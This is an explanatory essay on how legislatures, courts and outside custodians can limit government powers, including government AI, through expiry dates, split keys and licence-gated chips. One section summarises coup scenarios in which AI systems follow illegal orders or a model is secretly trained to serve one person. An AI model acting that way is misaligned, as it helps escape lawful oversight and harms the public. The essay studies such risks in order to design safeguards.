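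Expiry dates on government powers are much older than electronic surveillance. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In *Federalist* No. 26, Hamilton defended this limit as a way to make legislators regularly reconsider whether to keep an army, and vote on it in public. But an expiry date is a weak check on something legislators think they can't do without. Congress has funded an army ever since, and the vote long ago became routine.

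### Section 702 lapses

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date and, before 2026, had always renewed it in time, usually after a fight over whether to require a warrant for those searches.

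The latest renewal was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and then on the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Congress instead extended the law to April 30. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hours before the new deadline, Congress extended the law again, to June 12. The House approved that extension 261–111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

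By early June, a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement seemed possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte headed the federal housing finance agency and was known for using that job to attack people the president saw as enemies. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that Democrats who normally side with the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. A last House vote failed, and Section 702 lapsed for the first time, as DiMolfetta (2026) had expected in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

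Legislators can withhold a power simply because they do not trust the person who will hold it. A major surveillance law lapsed over a personnel dispute, in which Democrats complained that Pulte would turn the intelligence against political opponents. That need not be a fault in the design, because who runs a surveillance programme is a fair thing to consider when deciding whether to continue it. A court could not have acted on the Democrats' worry, because Pulte had not yet done anything.

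### Why the collection continued

Surveillance went on the next morning as before. The reason is the way Section 702 divides the work between Congress, the executive and the surveillance court, which Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which describes how the agencies will choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they collect.
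2. The court approves it for up to one year. It does not approve each target.
3. The government sends directives to companies, ordering them to help.
4. If the law expires, every order and directive already in force continues until its own expiry date.

The court reportedly approved the current certification in March 2026, a month before the first deadline. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the law lapsed. A government that expects to lose a renewal vote could therefore get a new certification just beforehand and keep collecting for nearly a year after the law lapses.

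Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating anyway. A company that did so would risk a fine of $250,000 a day, and the surveillance court would have 30 days to resolve any challenge it brought. In a similar case in 2008, the court held that a directive issued under an earlier law was still binding after that law expired, and that the court could still enforce it against the company resisting it. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former top lawyer, told McDaniel that the lapse was "clearly" not a horrific risk, but thought it irresponsible for Congress to accept any avoidable risk.

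A transition clause of this kind addresses the objection that an expiry date might stop an operation halfway through, but it also removes much of the pressure that the date was supposed to create. Congress was able to leave Washington with the law about to lapse because almost nothing was going to change.

Once the certification ends, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do that for 350,000 people, many of whom would probably not meet the standard. In June two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would be an attempted override, but it would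 have less force than the law, because Congress has made statutes the exclusive basis for electronic surveillance inside the United States. Companies would also have good reason to refuse an order that did not protect them from lawsuits.

That dependence on companies gives the 2027 date some practical force. The communications are on computers owned by Google, Microsoft and others, whose lawyers will know when the directives run out. An agency with its own copy of an AI model would not need anyone's help to keep using it after the law expired.

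### Renewal as a bargain

The recurring deadline has probably changed how the FBI behaves. Its searches for Americans' information in the Section 702 collection fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it wrote the FBI's existing internal approval procedures into law. The figures do not prove that fear of losing the vote caused the decline, but the FBI has an obvious reason to reduce these searches when Congress must renew the law every few years.

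Supporters of the programme can also choose when to hold the vote. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of Section 702, wants to renew it before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him warning that "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits. Senator Ron Wyden has sought a warrant requirement for years. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

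Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress nearly always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12 that this would avoid a proper debate. An expiry date is meant to force a vote on one question. If the renewal is a few pages in a bill that also authorises warships and military construction, a member who opposes the renewal has to vote against all of that too, and the burden moves back to the people who want access to end.

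The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the 2027 defence bill on December 8, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, which cover the armed forces, intelligence agencies, the State Department, water projects and forests. Few members can weigh every provision of a bill like this before they vote.

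### The National Emergencies Act

In 1976, Congress tried to limit US presidents' emergency powers. Emergencies declared as far back as 1933 were still in force, and each gave the president special powers under other laws. The National Emergencies Act ended those old powers and made every new emergency expire after a year unless renewed. But the president, who uses the powers, can renew the emergency by publishing a notice. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025.

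The Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by passing a resolution, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court removed that option in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay in the United States. A law allowed either house of Congress to reverse such decisions, and the House reversed this one in 1975. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 laws with similar provisions.

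In 1985 Congress amended the Act to comply, so ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The main attempts to end an emergency since 2019 show how much difference this requirement makes.

| Emergency | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it; the House override failed, 248–181 |
| Southern border, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it; the Senate override failed, 53–36 |
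| Covid-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| Tariffs on Canada, 2025–2026 | 219–211 (February 2026) | 51–48 (April 2025) | The houses voted on separate resolutions, and neither became law |

Trump declared the border emergency after Congress refused to give him the money he wanted for a wall, and used it to redirect about $3.6 billion from military construction. Majorities in both houses, including some Republicans, voted twice to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed both resolutions. The first override fell 38 votes short in the House and the second seven short in the Senate. If the Act had required Congress to approve the emergency after a few weeks, the 59–41 vote in the Senate would have been enough to end it. Senator Mike Lee proposed that change in 2019, with a 30-day limit, but Congress did not adopt it.

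House leaders also protected the Canadian tariffs by delaying a vote. The Act requires the House to vote on a resolution within a set number of calendar days, so in March 2025 the majority passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count. The House eventually voted nine days before the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had relied on did not authorise tariffs.

The Covid-19 resolution succeeded mainly because the president already planned to end that emergency. Congress can easily end an emergency that the president no longer needs, but otherwise it needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

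### Two older and stricter designs

*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, describes how the Roman Republic handled emergencies. When Rome faced invasion or revolt, the Senate could call for a dictator, and one of the two consuls, the chief magistrates, named someone else to the post. The dictator had sweeping powers for at most six months. Because the people who declared an emergency did not receive the emergency powers, they had little reason to exaggerate the danger.

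The National Emergencies Act lets the president both declare an emergency and use the powers that follow. Section 702 separates the two roles a little better, because a court has to approve the certification, but the officials who write it also lead the agencies that benefit. An AI rule closer to the Roman one would let a legislative committee or a court decide that a crisis justified a measure such as live facial recognition across a city. The police would run the system but have no say in how long the crisis lasted.

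The Roman arrangement depended on dictators giving up power when their terms ended, and for centuries they did. In 82 BC Sulla, who had just won a civil war, became dictator with no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had loyal armies that the Senate could not take away. Leaving the decision to someone other than the person who holds power does little once that person can ignore it.

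Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A government could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then authorise emergency powers for about two months. The first two-month renewal would need 60 per cent of the vote, the second 70, and every later one 80. He took the idea partly from South Africa's constitution, which requires 60 per cent for second and later extensions.

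Ackerman's rising thresholds for renewal are meant to let a small minority stop an emergency that has gone on too long. A governing party usually needs some opposition votes to reach 60 per cent, and when the threshold is 80 per cent, just over a fifth of the legislature can end the powers by voting against renewal. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold the majority on the committees that supervise the government during an emergency, so that the people most inclined to vote no would have seen the evidence.

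The April 30 vote on Section 702 gives a sense of how demanding Ackerman's rule is. The 261 members in favour were 70.2 per cent of those voting, which would have narrowly met his second threshold but fallen 37 votes short of the third. The comparison is loose, because he designed the rule for temporary measures such as detention without trial, and Section 702 is a permanent programme. For such programmes, the rule would almost guarantee abolition within a year, regardless of their value.

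This is also the main objection to the rule for AI. A danger can outlast the political consensus about it, and a fifth of the legislators could demand unrelated favours for their votes. A government might also end one emergency and declare a slightly different one, starting again at a simple majority. But an agency's dependence on a system tends to grow with time, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, and making each renewal harder works against that tendency. The rule suits a power that everyone agrees should be rare, such as scanning every face in a capital after a terrorist attack, but is a bad fit for software that an office uses every day.

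### Denver's licence-plate readers

Denver's city council, which is the city's legislature, had a chance in 2025 to end police access to an AI system. The city used cameras from the company Flock Safety to photograph passing cars. Software reads the number plates and stores the time and place of each photograph, and police search these records for stolen cars and suspects. Some council members and residents worried that other police forces or federal immigration officers could use the records to track people.

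In May 2025 the council unanimously rejected a two-year extension of the contract, worth about $666,000. The cameras stayed on, and Mayor Mike Johnston's administration arranged a shorter extension for $498,500, just below the $500,000 at which a city contract needs the council's approval. In October he extended the contract again, until March 2026, at no cost to the city. He also announced new limits on sharing the data with other agencies and a financial penalty for Flock if it broke them.

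The council refused one contract, but Mayor Johnston obtained the same service through another that the council had no power to refuse, without needing to break any rule. He could fairly argue that the cameras help to solve serious crimes and that the new limits dealt with much of what critics had complained about. He might not have asked Flock for those limits without the council's vote.

In early 2026 Johnston announced that the city would replace Flock with a competitor, Axon, which also makes police body cameras. This was a real change for residents who objected to Flock's handling of the data, but less of one for those who objected to police keeping a record of where everybody drives, since a new supplier can record the same journeys.

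The council's power depended on the price of the contract, which has little to do with how much the system can reveal about people. Price is an especially poor trigger for AI, because software gets cheaper and a supplier may give it away for a few months to keep a customer. Oakland, California, uses a better trigger in its 2018 surveillance ordinance, which requires the city council's approval before the city acquires or uses surveillance technology, even when the technology is free.

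### What Congress has done about the government's own AI

Congress has banned the US government from using technology from suppliers it distrusted. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the defence act for 2019 effectively barred equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and that the one for 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. These laws protect the government from its suppliers, but Congress has been much more cautious about protecting the public from the government's use of AI, and has mostly asked for reports.

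The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives its own review of autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the waiver's reasons and duration. Congress did not reliably get this information before, but it still cannot cancel a waiver without passing a law, which the president could veto. If every waiver expired after 60 days unless Congress approved an extension, the Pentagon would have to persuade the committees instead of just informing them.

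The same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027, and to finish its own assessment of its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. For example, a targeting tool that 40 analysts rely on could be exempt.

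The final bill for 2027 adds a pilot programme on protecting data in AI systems and requirements for how much autonomy uncrewed ships must have. Neither provides a way to withdraw a system that the military has misused.

After the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, some senators wanted the department to know more about the models it buys. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have the secretary set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Companies would report to the department, which could help it notice a dangerous model, but companies and members of Congress would learn little from the reports about what the department does with a safe one.

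Three broader proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others.

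These proposals target the companies that build AI. A blocked model might become unavailable to government agencies too, as Mythos 5 did for parts of the NSA in June, but the reason would be that the model was dangerous. If an agency used a reliable model to track journalists, the new regulator would have no obvious ground to intervene. The regulator would also answer to the same president as the agency.

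## Nuclear weapons and encryption keys held by separate custodians

A custodian is a body other than the user that physically holds something the user needs. Congress used one in 1946, when it gave a civilian agency control of the country's atomic bombs, and the armed forces had almost none of their own until 1954. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed using two, dividing the keys to encrypted telephones between two agencies so that police could not decode a call without help from both. Congress has not given anyone outside the executive branch a way to take an AI system away from the military.

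### Civilian custody of the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilians, which took over the army's bombs at the end of that year. The Act also let the president "from time to time" order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so he could transfer them without asking Congress or the commissioners. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, stresses that this clause concerns who has the weapons, not who may use them.

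The military asked for custody in July 1948, weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, put their cases to President Truman on July 21. The military argued chiefly that whoever delivers a bomb should be familiar with it and that a single chain of command should control it, according to a note in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948). Lilienthal replied that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it would have enormous diplomatic consequences. He also thought the AEC could maintain and improve it more efficiently.

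In the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), Lilienthal describes Army Secretary Kenneth Royall complaining that 98% of the money for atomic energy went to weapons, which he said made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal wrote that if Truman was wondering whether he could trust the military with the bomb, Royall's performance could not have reassured him.

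Truman refused the request. A week earlier, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, he had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. In a public statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1948), he said that custody of atomic weapons belonged with "the civil authorities". In private he told Forrestal that the coming election had influenced him and that he might reconsider after it. AEC custody helped Truman prevent officers from deciding when to use the bomb, but it did not restrain Truman himself.

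### How the military gained custody

Early atomic bombs came as a capsule containing the uranium or plutonium and a separate assembly that could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. The AEC could keep the capsules while the military stored and practised with everything else. Wainstein considers this separation key to how the dispute ended, because presidents could concede custody to the military gradually.

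| Year | What the president had allowed | Share of stockpile in military hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without capsules, for training and for bases in Britain | 0% |
| 1951 | Nine complete bombs for the air force | 2% |
| 1954 | Capsules to match the bombs already on Guam and aboard ships | 10% |
| 1956 | Many more bombs at bases, but the AEC keeps custody of any above 600 kilotons | 38% |
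| 1958 | Further increases each year | 54% |
| 1959 | Custody of all bombs at bases, whatever their size | 68% |
| 1961 | All but a small reserve | About 90% |
| 1966 | All but 1,800 weapons | About 94% |
| 1967 | Everything | 100% |

The shares up to 1959 are calculated from Wainstein's counts for the end of June each year. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978) gives a higher figure for 1959, about 82%. Wellerstein observes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that no single decision ended civilian custody. The AEC was not always consulted. When its chairman, Gordon Dean, found out in April 1951 that the military had asked for complete bombs, he called the White House, but Truman had already decided.

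The military's most persistent argument was that handing over the bombs would take too long. In 1953 the AEC estimated that an order to do so would reach its storage sites twelve minutes after the president gave it. The Defense Department thought this optimistic, since staff would have to contact many people in scattered places during an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays. By then the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to carry them, so a surprise attack was a danger.

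In April 1956 President Eisenhower agreed that the Atomic Energy Commission's finished weapons would pass to the military automatically if one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency. This meant the military could override the commission's custody by its own declaration. A 1960 revision required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, or from a higher authority.

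Bombs in a few central depots were an easy target, and commanders wanted them near the aircraft that would carry them. Once the bombs were dispersed, the AEC had to station its own employees at air bases and on ships to keep custody of the largest ones. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that a civilian on a warship, even with a good cover story, could reveal to an enemy that it carried nuclear weapons. So the AEC began appointing military officers as its custodians, on ships in 1956 and at all bases in 1957. A ship's captain then held the bombs on the AEC's behalf and would also have been the one to use them. The AEC kept legal custody but no longer had an employee on board who could refuse to release them.

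Maintenance had originally been the AEC's best argument. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said in 1948 that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after. But the AEC never hired enough people to do the work itself. At one storage site around 1950, it had eleven employees alongside about 500 military personnel, who inspected and repaired the bombs under AEC supervision. After a few years, nobody could seriously claim the military was incapable of the work.

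Later designs sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) no longer had a small, separate part it could keep. Wellerstein points out that engineers could have designed weapons to suit civilian custody if that had been the government's main concern. The sealed designs made separate custody impractical, but they were adopted partly because officials had already stopped insisting on it.

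The AEC once tried to slow a transfer. In February 1961 its acting chairman held up Eisenhower's last directive so that the new president, John F. Kennedy, could review it. The Joint Chiefs protested, and Kennedy approved the transfers for American forces in May. The AEC released some of the weapons, then paused again to ask what Kennedy had meant by keeping a "substantial reserve". The AEC delayed the transfers by a few months, but production was running late during that time anyway.

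*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* gave Kennedy's national security adviser a summary of the AEC's own history of the subject. According to the summary, concerted efforts to defend civilian control ended in spring 1956. In 1966 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up the agency's remaining weapons, which were already stored at military sites. This would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the two agencies signed the agreement in March.

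### Coded locks

By 1960, American nuclear bombs were mounted on allied countries' aircraft in Europe that could take off within 15 minutes. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected them that year. At one airfield, the only visible American control over an armed plane with a foreign pilot was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The committee doubted that this was legal and recommended fitting every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe with a coded lock, known as a permissive action link. In April 1962, President Kennedy ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop such locks for weapons assigned to allied forces.

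Early electronic locks on nuclear weapons needed a four-digit code. Later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses or an attempt to bypass the lock. The military could now keep a bomb on an aircraft, ready to use quickly, while nobody at the base could set it off until the code arrived. Civilian guards had never provided both speed and control, and the locks probably made it easier for the government to do without them.

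But senior military commands held the codes to the locks and would send them out on the president's order, so the locks did not create a new custodian outside the executive. They protected the president against a rogue officer or an ally, as the AEC's custody once had, but gave nobody the power to refuse the president. The navy's submarines went without the locks, partly because messages might not reach a submarine in time.

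A lock also protects very little if the people it is meant to restrain can choose the code. According to a well-known story, the air force set the launch code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that the story confuses locks inside weapons with other systems that control their use. If the story is true, the officers in charge of those missiles left an outside control in place but made it ineffective.

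### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s American police and intelligence agencies feared that cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret method designed by the NSA and still let the government decode them. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had its own serial number and its own key, a string of 80 binary digits, or bits.
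2. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave them to different agencies.
3. At the start of a call, the chip sent out its serial number and the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its own key.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap read the serial number, obtained both parts from the agencies, rebuilt the chip's key and used it to decode the call.

To see how the split worked, suppose the chip's key were just four bits, 1011. A computer picks four random bits, say 0110, and gives them to agency A. It then compares them with the key one position at a time, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, and gives the result to agency B.

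| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Chip's key | 1 0 1 1 |
| Agency A's part (random) | 0 1 1 0 |
| Agency B's part | 1 1 0 1 |

Comparing the two parts by the same rule produces 1011 again. Agency A cannot learn anything about the key from its own part. If the key were 0000, agency B would hold 0110, and if it were 1111, agency B would hold 1001. All 16 possible keys remain equally likely to agency A, and the same is true for agency B.

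Cutting the key in half would be much less secure. An agency that held the first two bits of a four-bit key would have only four keys left to try. With a real 80-bit key, holding half the bits would reduce the possibilities from about a trillion trillion to about a trillion, which a determined attacker could search.

Either agency could therefore block access by withholding its part of the key. If either agency lost its part, the key would be unrecoverable. Other schemes reduce this risk by letting, for example, any three of five holders rebuild the key.

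### Who held the keys

In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno chose two agencies to each hold one part of the Clipper encryption keys: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and a computing office in the Treasury. Critics objected that both answered to the president. The Treasury also ran the Secret Service and the Customs Service, which conducted their own investigations, and NIST had worked with the NSA on the Clipper standard. Splitting the keys made it hard for a single corrupt employee or burglar to obtain them, but gave much less protection against an administration that wanted both parts.

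Wiretap law still required police to get a court order in most cases, so a judge outside the executive had a legal say but held no part of the key. The two agencies released their parts when investigators certified that they had legal authority, without reviewing the case for the wiretap. The Justice Department's procedures stated that breaking them would not give a defendant grounds to exclude the evidence.

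Government agencies were a practical choice because they had secure buildings and could answer urgent requests at night, whereas a private company might go bankrupt or sell itself to a foreign owner. Some critics still wanted a court or a private organisation to hold at least one part. The cryptographer Silvio Micali had proposed in 1992 that users divide their keys among several trustees. A trustee outside the government could have refused an improper request without risking dismissal by the president.

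The administration moved partway towards this. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that a future system should allow private companies to hold keys. The following year, officials offered looser export rules for some encryption software if approved private holders kept the keys. Private custody answered the complaint about independence, but many opponents did not want anyone to hold keys to their conversations. Whoever owned it, a collection of keys would also attract thieves and spies.

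### Why Clipper failed

Nearly all of the roughly 320 public comments on the Clipper standard opposed it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to encrypt calls with Clipper so that police could not decode them. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the data meant for police was genuine. There were only 65,536 possible checksums, so Blaze could try random data in its place until some passed, which took about 42 minutes on average.

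The flaw was embarrassing, but weak demand did more damage. The government could not make people buy Clipper phones, and they could choose other encryption products whose keys no one else held. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt. By 1996 the chip was effectively defunct, although the administration kept promoting other key-recovery methods for several years.

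Clipper failed because its users could buy something else, and a government agency that dislikes its AI custodian might do the same. The mathematics of splitting a key is sound and did not cause the failure. Clipper did not last long enough for anyone to learn whether NIST or the Treasury would have refused an improper request.

### Copies

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that nobody can copy a warhead. Making another one takes uranium or plutonium from large, expensive plants, and the AEC ran those plants and tracked their output. When the military returned an obsolete weapon for the AEC to recover its material, the military no longer had it.

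A president could, at least in principle, have reversed the transfers of the 1950s by ordering the bombs back into the AEC's depots. An agency that returned a model's weights, however, could keep a hidden copy. A custodian that wants to be able to end access to a model therefore has to keep every usable copy from the beginning.

Clipper's keys were more like weights in this respect. NIST and the Treasury could refuse to release a key, but they had no technical means of taking it back once they had released it. Investigators had to stop decoding calls when their legal authority ran out, but by then they had rebuilt the chip's key, and anyone who kept a copy could have gone on using it. The same key would also unlock any recorded earlier calls from that phone.

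The argument that waiting for a custodian's approval takes too long is weaker for much government AI than it was for the bomb. Missile crews might have had minutes to respond to an attack, but a search of millions of recorded phone calls can usually wait an hour for approval. An AI system that helps to shoot down missiles may have even less time than the crews did.

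## Proposed ways to give outsiders control over government AI

Neither the Atomic Energy Commission nor the agencies that held the Clipper keys were in a strong position to refuse a president. Several recent proposals would put someone outside the government in a strong position to refuse a president over government AI. Most have not been put into practice, and some need hardware that nobody has built.

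### Orders that nobody can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will gradually stop needing their citizens as work is automated. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes a faster way this could happen: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The report concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025. But the leader would not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

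One of the report's scenarios involves no conspiracy. During a crisis, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, so when the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order. In other scenarios, a developer secretly trains a model to serve one person, or a few officials keep the most powerful hacking and planning systems for themselves.

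Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies the argument to everyday government. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. Officials also resist by working slowly. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars, adds that the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison because employees spoke up. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not contact a journalist or fear prosecution under the next president.

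These are predictions, and human staff are not always a reliable safeguard either. In 2008, NSA analysts unknowingly used thousands of unapproved numbers to search phone records. But even without a coup, an agency that automates its surveillance analysis gradually loses some of the people who might have objected to a particular target.

### Renewal keys shared among custodians

One proposal is to make a government's access expire unless several custodians renew it. For example, a model could stop on a set date unless at least three of five custodians sign a renewal. Each would sign with its own secret key, and the computer that runs the model would check the signatures. The custodians would never release their keys, and each signature would cover only one period, whereas the Clipper agencies released parts of a key that investigators could then keep.

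Sharing the decision protects against both a corrupt custodian and a missing one. The following figures are invented, and they assume that what happens to one custodian does not affect the others. Say there is a 20% chance that the government controls any given custodian, who then signs whatever it wants. The chance that it controls a majority is the sum of three cases:

- exactly three custodians: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
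- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

The total is 5.8%, compared with 20% for a single custodian. (There are ten ways to pick three custodians out of five, and five ways to pick four.)

A legitimate renewal fails if three or more custodians are unavailable on the renewal date. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the same calculation gives a failure risk of 0.81% + 0.045% + 0.001%, or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian. Changing the number of signatures required lowers one risk and raises the other.

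| Signatures needed from five custodians | Chance the government controls enough of them | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

The advantage disappears if one official can dismiss all five custodians. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this official wants an improper renewal and replaces anyone who objects with someone who will sign. That alone brings the risk back to 20%. The original 5.8% risk still applies in the other 80% of cases, so the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.058, or about 25%.

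If five heads of US executive agencies held the keys, a president could come close to controlling all five keys after *Trump v. Slaughter* by replacing the holders. A judge, a legislative auditor, a university and two companies would be harder for a president to replace together, though *Bowsher v. Synar* makes it doubtful that Congress could give a key to its own auditors.

China has built a system with a similar division, for a different purpose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national register that links AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to the people responsible for them. The Ministry of Public Security knows the people's identities, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither alone can identify an agent's owner. He, Shan and colleagues, some of whom work for bodies that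 run the system, concede that a state able to compel both agencies defeats the separation, but argue that compelling them at least leaves a record in two places. Dismissing five custodians would also be conspicuous, which helps if the press and legislature are free to respond.

The most serious objection is that a country could lose its AI during a war. An enemy might cut communications or attack the custodians' offices, making several custodians unavailable at once, and the 0.9% figure would no longer hold. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. Longer licences make an interruption less likely but let abuse continue longer. With monthly renewals, an agency that begins misusing a system the day after a renewal has almost a month before anyone can refuse the next one.

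The rule for custodians who do not answer matters as much. If silence counts as consent, the government benefits from keeping custodians out of reach. If silence counts as refusal, an enemy benefits from keeping them out of reach. A sensible compromise would exclude missile defence and apply the scheme to systems such as domestic surveillance, where an interruption of a few days is unlikely to cause a defeat in battle.

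### Licences that expire unless renewed

The custodians' signatures matter only if the system stops without them. In a supplier-run service, the supplier or cloud company can close the account when a licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of control as usable today. An isolated deployment would need something inside the government's own machines to enforce the licence's expiry date.

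Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into every AI chip. Each works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computation.
4. The allowance falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops doing a small but essential part of the chip's work.

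The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The chip stops by default, so the authority does not have to get an "off" signal to a machine that someone has disconnected from the internet. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits to unlock the chip.

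Other versions are less abrupt. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Ansari cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance.

None of these proposals is ready to use. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to control AI through hardware and concluded that off-switches inside chips still need research. One estimate in the review is that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A system requiring several parties to approve a large training run cryptographically is further off and has no prototype. Existing chips can check that their built-in software is genuine, so a weaker version could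 arrive sooner.

Petrie's design also makes the wartime problem worse in one respect, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A base that lost electricity in an attack would need new licences before its AI worked again, even if the old ones had days left.

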